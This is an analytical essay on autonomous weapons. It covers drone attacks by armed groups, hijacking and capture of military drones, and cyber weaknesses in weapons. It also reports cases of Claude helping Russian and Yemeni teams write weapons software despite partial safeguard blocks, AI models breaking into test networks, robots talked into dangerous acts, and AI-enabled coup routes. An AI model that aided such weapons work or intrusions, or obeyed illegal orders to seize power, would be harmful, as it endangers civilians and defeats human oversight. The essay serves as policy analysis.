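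The Islamic State made early use of shop-bought drones as weapons. In October 2016, one of its drones exploded after Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq picked it up, killing two of them. During the battle for Mosul in the following months, it dropped grenades and small bombs on Iraqi troops from commercial quadcopters. The Houthis, with Iranian help, can strike much farther away. They killed three people in Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles in January 2022, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, and killed a man in Tel Aviv with a drone in July 2024.

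Drone attacks are now common among much smaller groups. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that compiles records of political violence, counts 469 non-state groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025, and non-state groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year. The total includes gangs that may have used a drone only once, so it is a better measure of how widely drone attacks have spread than of how much damage they do.

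Mexico and Colombia have the clearest yearly figures. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* reports the Mexican defence ministry's figures, and The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives the Colombian ones.

| Country | Counted by | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Defence ministry | 5 | 107 | 233 | 260 (first half) | – | – |
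| Colombia | Defence ministry | – | – | – | 0 | 61 | 333 |
| Colombia | ACLED | – | – | – | 1 | 38 | 149 |

The two Colombian counts for 2025 differ by a factor of more than two, probably because the ministry receives reports from every patrol while ACLED depends largely on published reports. Both counts rose steeply, and the attacks spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Most hit police, soldiers or rival groups, but attacks affecting civilians also rose sharply.

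Mexico's later figures are harder to reconcile. Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) combines official records with other counts to reach a total of more than a thousand drone attacks since 2020. It also reports 221 incidents and 77 deaths between 2021 and 2025. It calls all 221 incidents lethal, which is impossible with only 77 deaths. These counts work out to about one death for every three incidents.

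DroneXL (2026) reports that the dataset attributes 42 incidents to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, about half of those with a named culprit, and leaves 136 unattributed. Incidents attributed to another cartel, La Nueva Familia Michoacana, rose from 6 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, then fell to 2 in 2025. Latin Times cites a study from late 2025 that found attacks across Mexico had more than doubled in 2024.

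In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the armed group that uses drones most is Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate. ACLED credits it with over 100 cases of drone violence since 2023. Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* cites ACLED's count of at least 69 JNIM drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali alone, and around 20 strikes by two Islamic State affiliates, mostly in Nigeria. In January 2026, the Islamic State's Sahel branch sent nearly a dozen armed drones against troops at the international airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, according to ADF Magazine. The magazine also says the Houthis are helping al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's Somali branch develop drones, so one armed group can now supply another. The two Somali groups still use drones mainly to scout, but GNET reports that the Islamic State branch first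 used them in combat in early 2025.

According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, Haugstvedt found that most armed groups overwhelmingly strike soldiers and police, while Mexican cartels hit civilians and private property far more often. Haugstvedt thinks the cartels bomb farming communities to weaken support for their rivals.

### Whether any group has used a drone that picks its own targets

As far as anyone has reported, a person flew the drone or gave it a fixed destination in the attacks behind these counts. There is no documented case of an insurgent, terrorist or criminal group using a drone that searched for its own target and attacked it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) lists two cases so far of killings by such drones: the Ukrainian manufacturer's test near Bakhmut in 2024 and the Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia. Both sets of drones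 served a state's war effort.

The absence of reported cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because attack counts record that a drone exploded but seldom how it navigated. Ukrainian experts could examine the Zaporizhzhia drones because they had wreckage, the skill to analyze its software and a strong reason to investigate. Few people examine drone wreckage in Michoacán or northern Mali.

Armed groups already use cruder weapons that kill without a person choosing the victim. Semanario ZETA's article opens with a photograph of a *narcomina*, a traffickers' landmine, exploding in Michoacán. A group that plants mines near villages is unlikely to object morally to a drone that works on the same principle.

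The project that comes closest to a non-state autonomous drone program is Russian. Anthropic found a team that began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of small attack drones. The software could select targets, including people, and order the detonation with no human in the loop. The team had trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", and used a location in Ukraine's Donetsk region as its demonstration target. It tested the swarm only in simulation, though it loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

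Anthropic judges that the team were freelancers who did both civilian and military work, not a Russian state body. They claimed funding from the defence ministry and two other Russian institutions, but Anthropic could not verify this. They were working for one side in a war between states, so the case is poor evidence of what a cartel would do. But it shows that a small team outside the arms industry can get as far as a simulation in a few months. Anthropic, which banned the accounts, is the only source for the case and saw only what the team did with its product.

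Armed groups may be slow to adopt autonomous weapons partly because states have had few to pass on. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that weapons able to identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target with no human action had not appeared by the end of 2025. Another likely reason is that piloted drones still work well for these groups. Jamming pushed Russia and Ukraine towards autonomy, but an armed group fighting a village militia faces no jamming. Armed groups will probably want autonomy more as police and armies buy jammers, although piloted drones can also resist jamming if they are controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable.

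### Attempts, successes and severity

Kempkey and colleagues offer a simple model for thinking about what wider access would do. They built it for catastrophic terrorism in general, including biological attacks, and not for drones in particular:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often groups try an attack, the success rate is the probability that an attempt works, and severity is the average harm when it does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the armed groups in a region attempt 50 drone attacks a year, one in five succeeds, and a successful attack kills two people on average. Multiplying the three gives an expected harm of 50 × 0.2 × 2 = 20 deaths a year. If fighters come home from a war with better skills and the success rate doubles, the figure rises to 40. If autonomy then lets one person launch several drones at once and severity triples,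 it rises to 50 × 0.4 × 6 = 120, six times the original figure, although the attempt rate has not changed. Defences that cut the success rate to one in ten would reduce it to 30.

The three numbers can also affect each other. If AI leads inexperienced people to try, the attempt rate rises, but the average success rate may fall because beginners fail more often.

Kempkey and colleagues judge how likely each term in the formula is to rise, rather than giving it a value. They use a scale from British intelligence on which "likely" means roughly 55–75% and "a realistic possibility" 40–50%. They think the transfer of skills and weapons from war zones is likely to raise the success rate but unlikely to raise the attempt rate, because training doesn't give anyone a new motive. They consider a rise in severity unlikely for now, but a realistic possibility if AI capabilities start to spread by the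 same routes. These percentages describe their confidence that a term will rise at all, so a "likely" increase could still be tiny.

They also give reasons why severity might stay low. Many groups depend on local people for recruits, money and shelter, and would lose that support if they slaughtered people indiscriminately. This restraint seems weaker among the cartels in Haugstvedt's study, which deliberately attack villages. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without producing a surge of sophisticated attacks, because obtaining materials, testing a device and avoiding the police are harder than getting instructions.

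Kempkey and colleagues' main finding about the present is that human skill, not AI, has spread so far. The Mexican figures fit this, but they don't show that the skill came from Ukraine. As the researchers point out, attacks rose from 5 to 260 before the reports of cartel members training in Ukraine.

A month after that paper appeared, Anthropic published a case that complicates its finding. A cell in northern Yemen had used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance and control software for a rocket and to work on longer-range missiles. The cell ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. By the time Anthropic banned them, they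 had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

AI help with weapons has reached at least one group in a conflict zone, through an ordinary commercial service rather than from a battlefield. The group already had hardware and people who understood it, and the AI replaced only part of the expertise the group needed. The failed test suggests that the rest of that expertise still matters, though this may change as models improve. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models were worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier.

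### The dispute over "slaughterbots"

The greatest disagreement is about how much harm this spread could do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because an attacker needs only more of them to do more harm. In *Robots in war*, he writes that a million autonomous weapons "need just a few people to acquire and program them", whereas a million Kalashnikovs are useless without a million soldiers and a state to feed and train them. He expects this to shift power from legitimate states towards terrorists and criminals. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them.

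Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He accepted that terrorists might one day kill people with small autonomous drones, but he argued that the film's massacres depended on implausible assumptions. Governments would have to mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction and then fail to keep them from terrorists. The terrorists would have to be capable of a large coordinated attack, and there would have to be no effective defence. Russell and three colleagues defended the film in the same magazine a month later.

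Later events have weakened Scharre's doubts about mass production more than his other arguments. Ukraine now makes millions of small attack drones a year, though most need pilots and are much bigger than the ones in the film. Scharre was also confident that governments could keep military weapons from terrorists, but that matters less because most of the groups ACLED counts could arm civilian drones instead.

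He has been right so far about large coordinated attacks. A state carried out the best-known one. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields. Russell's side can point out that Russia's air defences did not stop the drones. But the operation took a national intelligence service about a year and a half to prepare, and by President Zelensky's account each drone had its own operator. Software could replace the operators, but people would still have had to rent the lorries and get them past the Russian police.

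No armed group has used close to that many drones in one attack, but a few can be enough for a massacre. In October 2023 drones bombed a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and killed at least 89 people, according to the country's health ministry. The attack depended more on a packed crowd in the open than on autonomy. Nobody claimed responsibility, and the government blamed terrorist groups.

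Whether a drone swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction depends on the definition. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* defines such weapons by one person's ability to directly cause many deaths, but that would also include a truck bomb. The UN's 1948 definition covers atomic, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons of comparable destructive effect. A swarm carrying ordinary explosives would need an extremely large number of drones to meet the UN definition. Far fewer might be enough if they spread chemical, biological or radioactive material. Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek raised this possibility in 2018, and Kempkey and colleagues take it seriously. A group would then also have to overcome the obstacles to obtaining those weapons.

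The war in Ukraine has tested defences against drones more thoroughly than either side could have expected in 2017. Both armies jam radio links, hang nets over roads, shoot at drones with shotguns and ram them with other drones. These measures stop a large share of attacks, but many still get through. UN human rights monitors found that in January 2025 short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in Ukraine than any other weapon.

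Defenders can't stop autonomous drones by jamming radio signals. Nets, guns and interceptors still work, but defenders have to put them in place beforehand. An army can do that along a supply road it uses every day. A city at peace would have to choose a few stadiums and stations to protect, and Scharre's case is much weaker for the places the city leaves unprotected.

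## How an enemy can take control of a machine in service

An enemy could also get an autonomous weapon by taking over one that someone else has launched. Hijacking a machine means taking control of it while it is working, or feeding it false signals, without owning it. Reporters use "hijack" and "hack" for almost anything an enemy does to a drone electronically, which makes the danger hard to judge. An enemy can blind the machine, give it a false position, capture it intact, or make it follow new orders.

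| What happens to the machine | What the enemy gains | How often this has happened in war |
|---|---|---|
| It loses its radio link or its sensors | The attack fails or goes astray | Every day in Ukraine |
| False signals mislead it about its position | It misses, crashes or lands in the wrong place | Regularly in Ukraine, though nobody has published a reliable count |
| The enemy captures it intact | Parts, the design and sometimes the software | Many times |
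| It obeys the enemy's orders | A working weapon, for as long as control lasts | A few claims, but no confirmed case in which an enemy fired a hijacked drone's weapons |

People mostly fear that an enemy will take control of an armed machine and use it to attack. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, the security specialist David Aitel describes a "nightmare scenario" in which an armed drone fires on friendly troops or an embassy. He says that an enemy only making a drone land is bad, but "not as bad as it could be".

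### American drones over Iraq

In December 2008, US forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from American drones. Insurgents had picked up the unprotected broadcasts with commercial software that cost as little as $26, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. When the story came out a year later, a senior defence official said there was no evidence that militants had jammed the drones or taken control of them. The video did give them information about which buildings and roads the military might be targeting, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*.

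This was less serious than anything in the table, because the drones' flight, cameras and controls still worked as usual. But the Wall Street Journal's headline used the words "hack" and "breach". The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* complained that such words led people to imagine Iraqi fighters commandeering Predators and their missiles. Some officers had worried that an enemy might alter the video before it reached commanders. An enemy who could do that would not need to control the aircraft, because its own crew might fire at whatever the false video showed. Senior members of the Joint Staff dismissed the concern.

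Ten years later, in February 2019, a commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq had come under Iranian control, and Iranian media published video as proof. Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019) matched the footage to the area around Haditha in western Iraq and dated it to between June 2016 and August 2017. The video shows a drone, probably a US Army Gray Eagle, making a forced landing, and then an explosion destroying what is almost certainly the same aircraft on the ground.

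Bellingcat concluded that the video was probably genuine but did not support the claim that the Guards had controlled the drone. Someone who could steer it could have crashed it much harder, or tried to fly it to territory Iran controlled. The Guards may only have been watching its video feed, as the insurgents had in 2008, or they may have got the recording from an American ally. Encrypting all the Predators and Reapers probably took until 2014, by Bellingcat's estimate, and the Gray Eagle belongs to a different service with its own network.

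### The stealth drone that Iran captured in 2011

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret stealth reconnaissance drone, with little visible damage. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had used false signals to make the drone land there (*Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*). American officials blamed a malfunction, but at the time they could not explain how Iran had obtained the aircraft intact.

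Most of the American specialists The Christian Science Monitor consulted did not believe the engineer. They doubted that Iran could even detect a stealth aircraft, let alone defeat its encryption. James Lewis of CSIS thought a hijacking was possible, but only with help from Russia or China. The more popular theory was that the drone malfunctioned and glided to a rough landing. Iran answered that a rough landing would have done more damage. Several experts then pointed out that Iran's display of the drone hid the landing gear, where such damage would show.

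The question is still open. The Aviationist (2026) treats both explanations as possible, while Janes says only that the drone "crashed". Iran has never publicly shown that it could do the same to a comparable aircraft, and in June 2019 it shot down a large American surveillance drone with a missile. Both facts count slightly against the engineer's story. Even if the story is true, Iran misled and captured the drone but did not send it on an Iranian mission.

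The capture did give Iran a design to copy. Iran unveiled a full-size copy, the Shahed-171 Simorgh, in May 2014 and an armed relative, the Saeqeh, in 2016. The Saeqeh carried four missiles under its body and had no apparent targeting system. Janes notes that carrying the missiles there would make it much easier to see on radar. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down one of these derivatives after it crossed into Israel from Jordan. An Israeli general told Defense News (2018) that the Iranians had "more or less duplicated" the original. But Israeli officers said they had tracked the drone since it took off in Syria, so it probably lacked the original's stealth.

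It is also unclear which derivative it was. The general called it a Shahed-171, but the Israeli drone analyst Tal Inbar saw no sign of a jet engine in the video, and Ynet's *Iran's 'mini B-2'* identifies it as a smaller model, the Shahed-141. According to Ynet, the family has rarely appeared in combat, apart from seven drones that Iran reportedly used against the Islamic State in Syria in 2021. In April 2026 the US military released video of a strike on what looked like another copy, though The Aviationist suspects that the targets may have been decoys. The capture's military value to Iran looks modest after fifteen years.

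### What each side has taken from the other in Ukraine

False signals are common in Ukraine, but it is hard to tell how well they work. On one night in December 2025, Russia launched 270 explosive Shahed drones and 196 decoys, and Ukraine's air force reported "shooting down or suppressing" 417 of them, or about 89%. That figure combines drones that gunners destroyed with drones that electronic measures sent astray.

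These numbers come from Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025). Despite its headline, the article describes false signals that make some Shaheds land. This does not immediately give Ukraine a weapon it can aim at Russia. Misleading a drone can also be dangerous, because it still carries its explosive and may come down on people neither side meant to attack.

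The closest case to a real takeover involves an unarmed drone. Ukrinform's *SOF unit seizes Russian recon drone in Chernihiv region* relays a claim by Ukraine's special forces that they intercepted control of a Russian Takhion, which does reconnaissance and helps direct artillery, and landed it in good condition. The special forces are the only witnesses, and they claim only to have landed the drone, which takes less control than sending it to attack a target.

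Intact captures are better documented, since the captor can show the machine. In September 2025 Ukrainians recovered an undamaged Geran-3, a Russian jet-powered attack drone, from a cornfield. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine recovers Russia’s undamaged Geran-3 jet kamikaze drone* reports that it had a camera, a live video link and a modem for remote control. Ukraine learned a good deal from it about how the design was developing. In 2026 Russian forces captured a Hornet, the American-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply roads 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that they took it apart but did not get the software that makes it work.

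Soldiers on both sides also repair small captured drones and fly them again, as armies have long done with captured rifles and tanks. This gives the enemy working weapons, but only one at a time and after some hours in a workshop. The more a drone's value lies in its software, the less an army gains by capturing it, provided the owner has protected the software. Russia apparently had not protected the software on the Zaporizhzhia drones.

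### Tests on American weapons

The best public evidence that intruders could take over a weapon's own computers comes from tests. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office, reviewed Pentagon test reports from 2012 to 2017 and found that nearly all the major weapon programmes tested had "mission-critical" weaknesses. Testers took full or partial control of weapons quickly and with fairly simple tools. In one case, two people got into a system in an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team could watch the operators' screens live and manipulate the system, and a third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

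The people using the weapons often noticed nothing. One test team worked for several weeks without being detected. In another test, operators did not suspect an attack when the system went down because it crashed so often. A third system correctly raised the alarm, but its warning light was always red, so the crew had stopped paying attention to it. One programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment.

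These results are old, and they do not show how often an enemy would succeed in war. The weapons were still under development, so their makers had time to fix flaws before use. The weapons tested included ships, aircraft, radios and satellites, and GAO deliberately left out details that could identify them, so we can learn little from the results about autonomous drones in particular. At least one system kept out remote intruders but not insiders or people with physical access. Officials in some programmes dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. But the tests were limited in scope and sophistication, and a hostile state could spend years on one weapon, so GAO thought the known weaknesses were probably a small share of the total.

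Congress's auditors followed up in March 2021 and found that the Pentagon was testing more and had better access to expertise. But some of the contracts they examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the military signed them, and contractors have little reason to build in protection that their customer has not ordered.

### A drone that nobody can call back

Removing the radio link is the simplest protection against a hijack by radio. When the governor of Zaporizhzhia region announced the first confirmed interception of an autonomous Molniya in July 2026, Ukraine had had to shoot it down, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). (The headline goes a little far, since somebody must have detected the drone in order to hit it.)

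The drone's own side cannot contact it either, so it will carry on with its attack even if a bus full of children stops at the target, a ceasefire begins, or the operators realise that they entered the wrong location.

Engineers can reduce this trade-off but not remove it. A fibre-optic cable leaves the pilot in control, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches. A radio link could instead accept only a command to abandon the attack. An enemy who forged that command could stop the drone but not aim it. The designers would still have to decide what the drone does when it receives no signal. If it stops, the enemy can defeat it by jamming, but if it carries on, the enemy can prevent the drone's users from calling off the attack by jamming the recall order. An army under heavy jamming has a strong incentive to choose a drone that carries on, so the trade-off will probably get worse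 as electronic warfare spreads.

A drone without a control link still receives data from outside. Someone loads its software and target before launch, and it may receive navigation signals in flight. Several programme officials told GAO that their weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct internet connection. GAO replied that weapons have more points of entry than people notice, including their radio and radar receivers.

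Autonomy also changes how many weapons an enemy can affect at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army has 1,000 drones and an enemy has a 1% chance of taking over any one of them. If the enemy has to take over each drone separately, it can expect to get about 10 and will practically never get all 1,000. If all the drones instead run the same program, the enemy might have a 1% chance of finding a flaw that lets it control the whole fleet, and otherwise get nothing. The average loss is 10 drones in both cases, but the shared program creates a realistic chance of losing all 1,000 in a day.

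An enemy may not have to break into drones that share software, because it may be able to exploit a flaw they all have. If the program fails to recognise a certain kind of vehicle, or confuses it with something else, every drone running it will make the same mistake until someone corrects the program. Human pilots make mistakes too, but they rarely all make the same one at the same moment.

Piloted drones can also share a weak point. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian forces in Ukraine from using Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range, though it did not expect the campaign to stop. One company's decision had weakened weapons along the whole front without any enemy breaking into them. Armies that want to avoid this dependence have another reason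 to let drones fly without a link.

### AI models that can break into networks

Finding a flaw in a weapon's software used to require scarce specialists, but during 2026 AI models became much better at this kind of work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and tests whether models can break into them. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network yet in every run they completed.

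AISI had spent five months on that network and, unlike in its earlier ones, had not planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before. AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

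The tests used a network that imitated the office computers of a fictional company, not a weapon. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) notes that the network was smaller than a typical one and had no security team on duty. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. Even an enemy with an excellent AI model would still have to connect to a drone in flight, which may run unusual software on unusual hardware, offer few connections and be gone in half an hour.

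In another experiment, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on industrial control systems in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. GAO had pointed out in 2018 that many weapons contain such systems; a warship may use them to run its engines and put out fires. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has some interest in alarming results, and its laboratory contained no weapons either. Robots that run on language models have a different weakness. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which people talked them into dangerous acts.

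The AISI result probably matters most for the ordinary computers around a weapon, such as those used by the manufacturer, the people who write its software and the unit that loads it. These computers are much more like the test network than a drone is. The Russian spies in Anthropic's report had already stolen the software for a drone's vision system. An enemy with stolen code and a capable model could look for a flaw that every copy shares. There is no public evidence that anyone has yet used AI to take over a weapon in this way.

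Access to such models is another limit, though perhaps a temporary one. AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop public users from carrying out cyberattacks. Safeguards matter less once similar abilities appear in models that anyone can download and alter. In AISI's tests, these downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in 2025. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI cautioned that this did not show whether downloadable models would match the latest jumps in ability.

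Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they then have to repair the weapons. Staff on one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Testing matters because an update can break something else, which is dangerous in an aircraft or missile. Some deployed weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular places. Cheap attack drones may have an advantage, because each flies only once and its users can load corrected software on the morning of the launch, if they have found the flaw by then.

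## How a ruler could replace soldiers who might refuse orders

An autonomous weapon can also fall into the wrong hands within the army that bought it, if a ruler turns it on the country's own people. David Hume described the traditional obstacle to this in 1741, writing that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

The modern argument starts from the same observation that a ruler who wants to crush a protest, or an officer who wants to seize power, needs many people, some of whom may refuse. Machines don't refuse, so a ruler with enough of them would no longer face this check, which has helped to end several regimes. Few dispute that rulers have needed many people so far, but it is less clear how often refusal has stopped them or how much machines would reduce that need.

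### When troops held back and when they fired

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, past thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, none of whom fired. Some militiamen had not turned up for duty, but hesitation among their superiors mattered more. Local party officials joined a public appeal for calm, and the police held back when the leadership in Berlin gave them no clear order. Leipzig is therefore only partly a case of refusal, though leaders have a good reason not to order their men to shoot if they doubt the men will obey.

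The coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 is a clearer case of troops resisting orders. Hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city. They wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was holding out. Alpha's men balked, several army commanders stalled, and a few tank crews changed sides. The coup collapsed within days.

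In Tunisia in January 2011, the police shot many protesters, but the army mostly did not fire on them. President Ben Ali fled on 14 January. In a popular story, the army chief, Rachid Ammar, refused an order to fire, but according to later accounts he may not have received one.

One general's refusal made little difference in Beijing in 1989. That May, Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, declined to lead it against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The authorities arrested him and found other officers to lead it. On the night of 3 June, his former troops did some of the worst shooting in a massacre that killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. Egyptian security forces also killed protesters in August 2013, including at least 817 people at one Cairo sit-in, by Human Rights Watch's count.

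Iran's forces killed far more people in January 2026, most of them on the 8th and 9th. Witnesses told a UN fact-finding mission that the forces fired lethal ammunition at crowds that posed no danger, according to JURIST's *UN resolution calls for investigation into Iran protest‑related human rights violations* (2026). The government put the dead at 3,117. The UN's special rapporteur reported at least 7,015 confirmed deaths by 15 February, with 11,744 more under review, based on figures from the Iranian rights group HRANA. Some estimates exceed 30,000. In March the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran (2026) was still investigating possible crimes under international law.

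Rulers can already get round soldiers' refusal by bringing in troops from distant provinces, hiring foreigners, or building a guard that answers to them personally. Dictatorships with personalised forces of this kind are more likely to repress mass protests and less likely to face them. A former Iranian official told the broadcaster Iran International that preparations since 2022 had included psychological training to kill. Armed machines would therefore add more to the power of an elected president whose officers have sworn to defend a constitution than to that of a dictator who already has a loyal guard.

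### How much defections matter

Famous cases prove little about how often refusal works. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. It counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. That happened in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

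They also write that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed. The figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities (46 times a 10% chance would be more than 100%). Suppose campaigns without defections have one success for every two failures, a 33% chance, leaving partial successes aside. Multiplying those odds by 46.5 gives about 23 successes for every failure, a 96% chance, so the chance of success nearly triples. E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review of the pair's later book, gives the book's figure as a 60% increase.

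Neither number shows that defections cause success, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish cause. They recorded any large defection up to the end of a campaign, so they could not separate soldiers who brought a government down from soldiers who deserted one that was already falling. Their design also misses campaigns that a government crushed at the start, which makes resistance look more successful than it is.

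One study unexpectedly found that nonviolent methods did not make defection significantly more likely. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) argue in *Disaggregating Defection* that such studies lump together different kinds of disloyalty. They found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while violent campaigns made them more likely to desert or change sides. Shirking is probably the easiest kind of refusal to overlook. Soldiers can shirk by arriving late, aiming high or reporting that the road was blocked, none of which a drone will do on purpose.

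This research is now disputed. Crabtree and Holbein's *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026) found misreported results in Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book that grew out of the article. Other results in the book changed after modest adjustments to the statistical models. The book's web page now carries an erratum and corrected tables dated April 2026. In August, Chenoweth and Stephan defended the evidence as "surprisingly strong" in the title of a working paper listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*. The dispute is mainly about whether nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones. The link between defection and success may still hold, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

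Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved no large defection by security forces. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civil servants and other civilians sometimes changed sides instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. A ruler with a robot army would still need people to collect taxes, run power stations and staff the courts.

A massacre can also fail politically even when every soldier obeys. On 12 November 1991, Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in Dili, East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. A British filmmaker recorded it, and the international outrage strengthened the independence movement. In 1999, nearly 80% of voters chose independence. Replacing soldiers with machines would not remove this check as long as somebody could film the killing. Cutting off communications weakens the check and costs much less than building a robot army.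 Iran shut down the internet and telephones on 8 January 2026.

### Who still has to cooperate

Armed machines still need people to operate and maintain them. Someone has to choose the area where they will operate, enter the types of target, fit the explosives, charge the batteries and drive the launchers into position. Engineers have to correct the software when opponents learn to fool it, and factories have to replace drones that fly only once. A foreign company can also withdraw something essential, as SpaceX did when it blocked Russian forces from using Starlink.

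Few of these people will be near the protest. A technician who loads target files at a distant base may not know whether the unit is about to attack rebels or students. Soldiers in a square can change their minds when they see the crowd, but the technician has to refuse before the launch. If the drone has no radio link, nobody can call it back afterwards.

In a hypothetical case, a battalion has 600 soldiers, a drone unit has 40 people, and each person has a 10% chance of refusing to attack a crowd. The battalion can still attack unless more than 200 soldiers refuse. In the drone unit, the ruler can replace 35 people within the hour, but not the other five, who include the commander and the engineer who loads the software. If any of those five refuses, the drones stay on the ground.

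| What we assume about refusal | Chance the battalion fails | Chance the drone unit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides alone | Practically zero | 41% |
| Everyone decides alone, and each of the five specialists has a stand-in | Practically zero | 5% |
| As above, but on one day in five a mutiny spreads to half of the soldiers | 20% | 5% |

When everyone decides independently, about 60 soldiers refuse and the battalion goes ahead without them. The drone unit works only if all five specialists agree, which has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). If the ruler trains a stand-in for each specialist, a post stays empty only when both people refuse. The chance of that is 1% for each post, so the chance that at least one of the five stays empty is about 5%.

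In this example, a small staff helps the ruler because it is easy to duplicate, and because five people at separate desks are less likely to start a mutiny than 600 who can see one another. But a smaller force isn't automatically more obedient. If word reached the specialists as well and they refused together, the stand-ins would be of little use. An engineer who can reprogram the drones is also more dangerous to a ruler than any private soldier, because the engineer could direct them at the palace.

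The comparison also overstates what drones can do. They can kill people and scatter a crowd, but they can't arrest anyone, search a flat or hold a television station. A coup needs people or capable ground robots for those tasks, and a dictatorship needs informers and jailers every day.

### Three routes to a coup with AI

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) looks further ahead, to AI systems that could do most of the work people now do in armies and governments, and so could replace the technicians as well as the soldiers. It describes three ways a small group could use these systems to take power.

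A head of state could openly fill the army with machines that obey the leader even when the orders are illegal. Each purchase might look like ordinary modernisation, especially if a rival country was buying similar systems. The machines would not have to defeat the whole army. Small forces have often carried out successful coups because other units waited to see who was winning.

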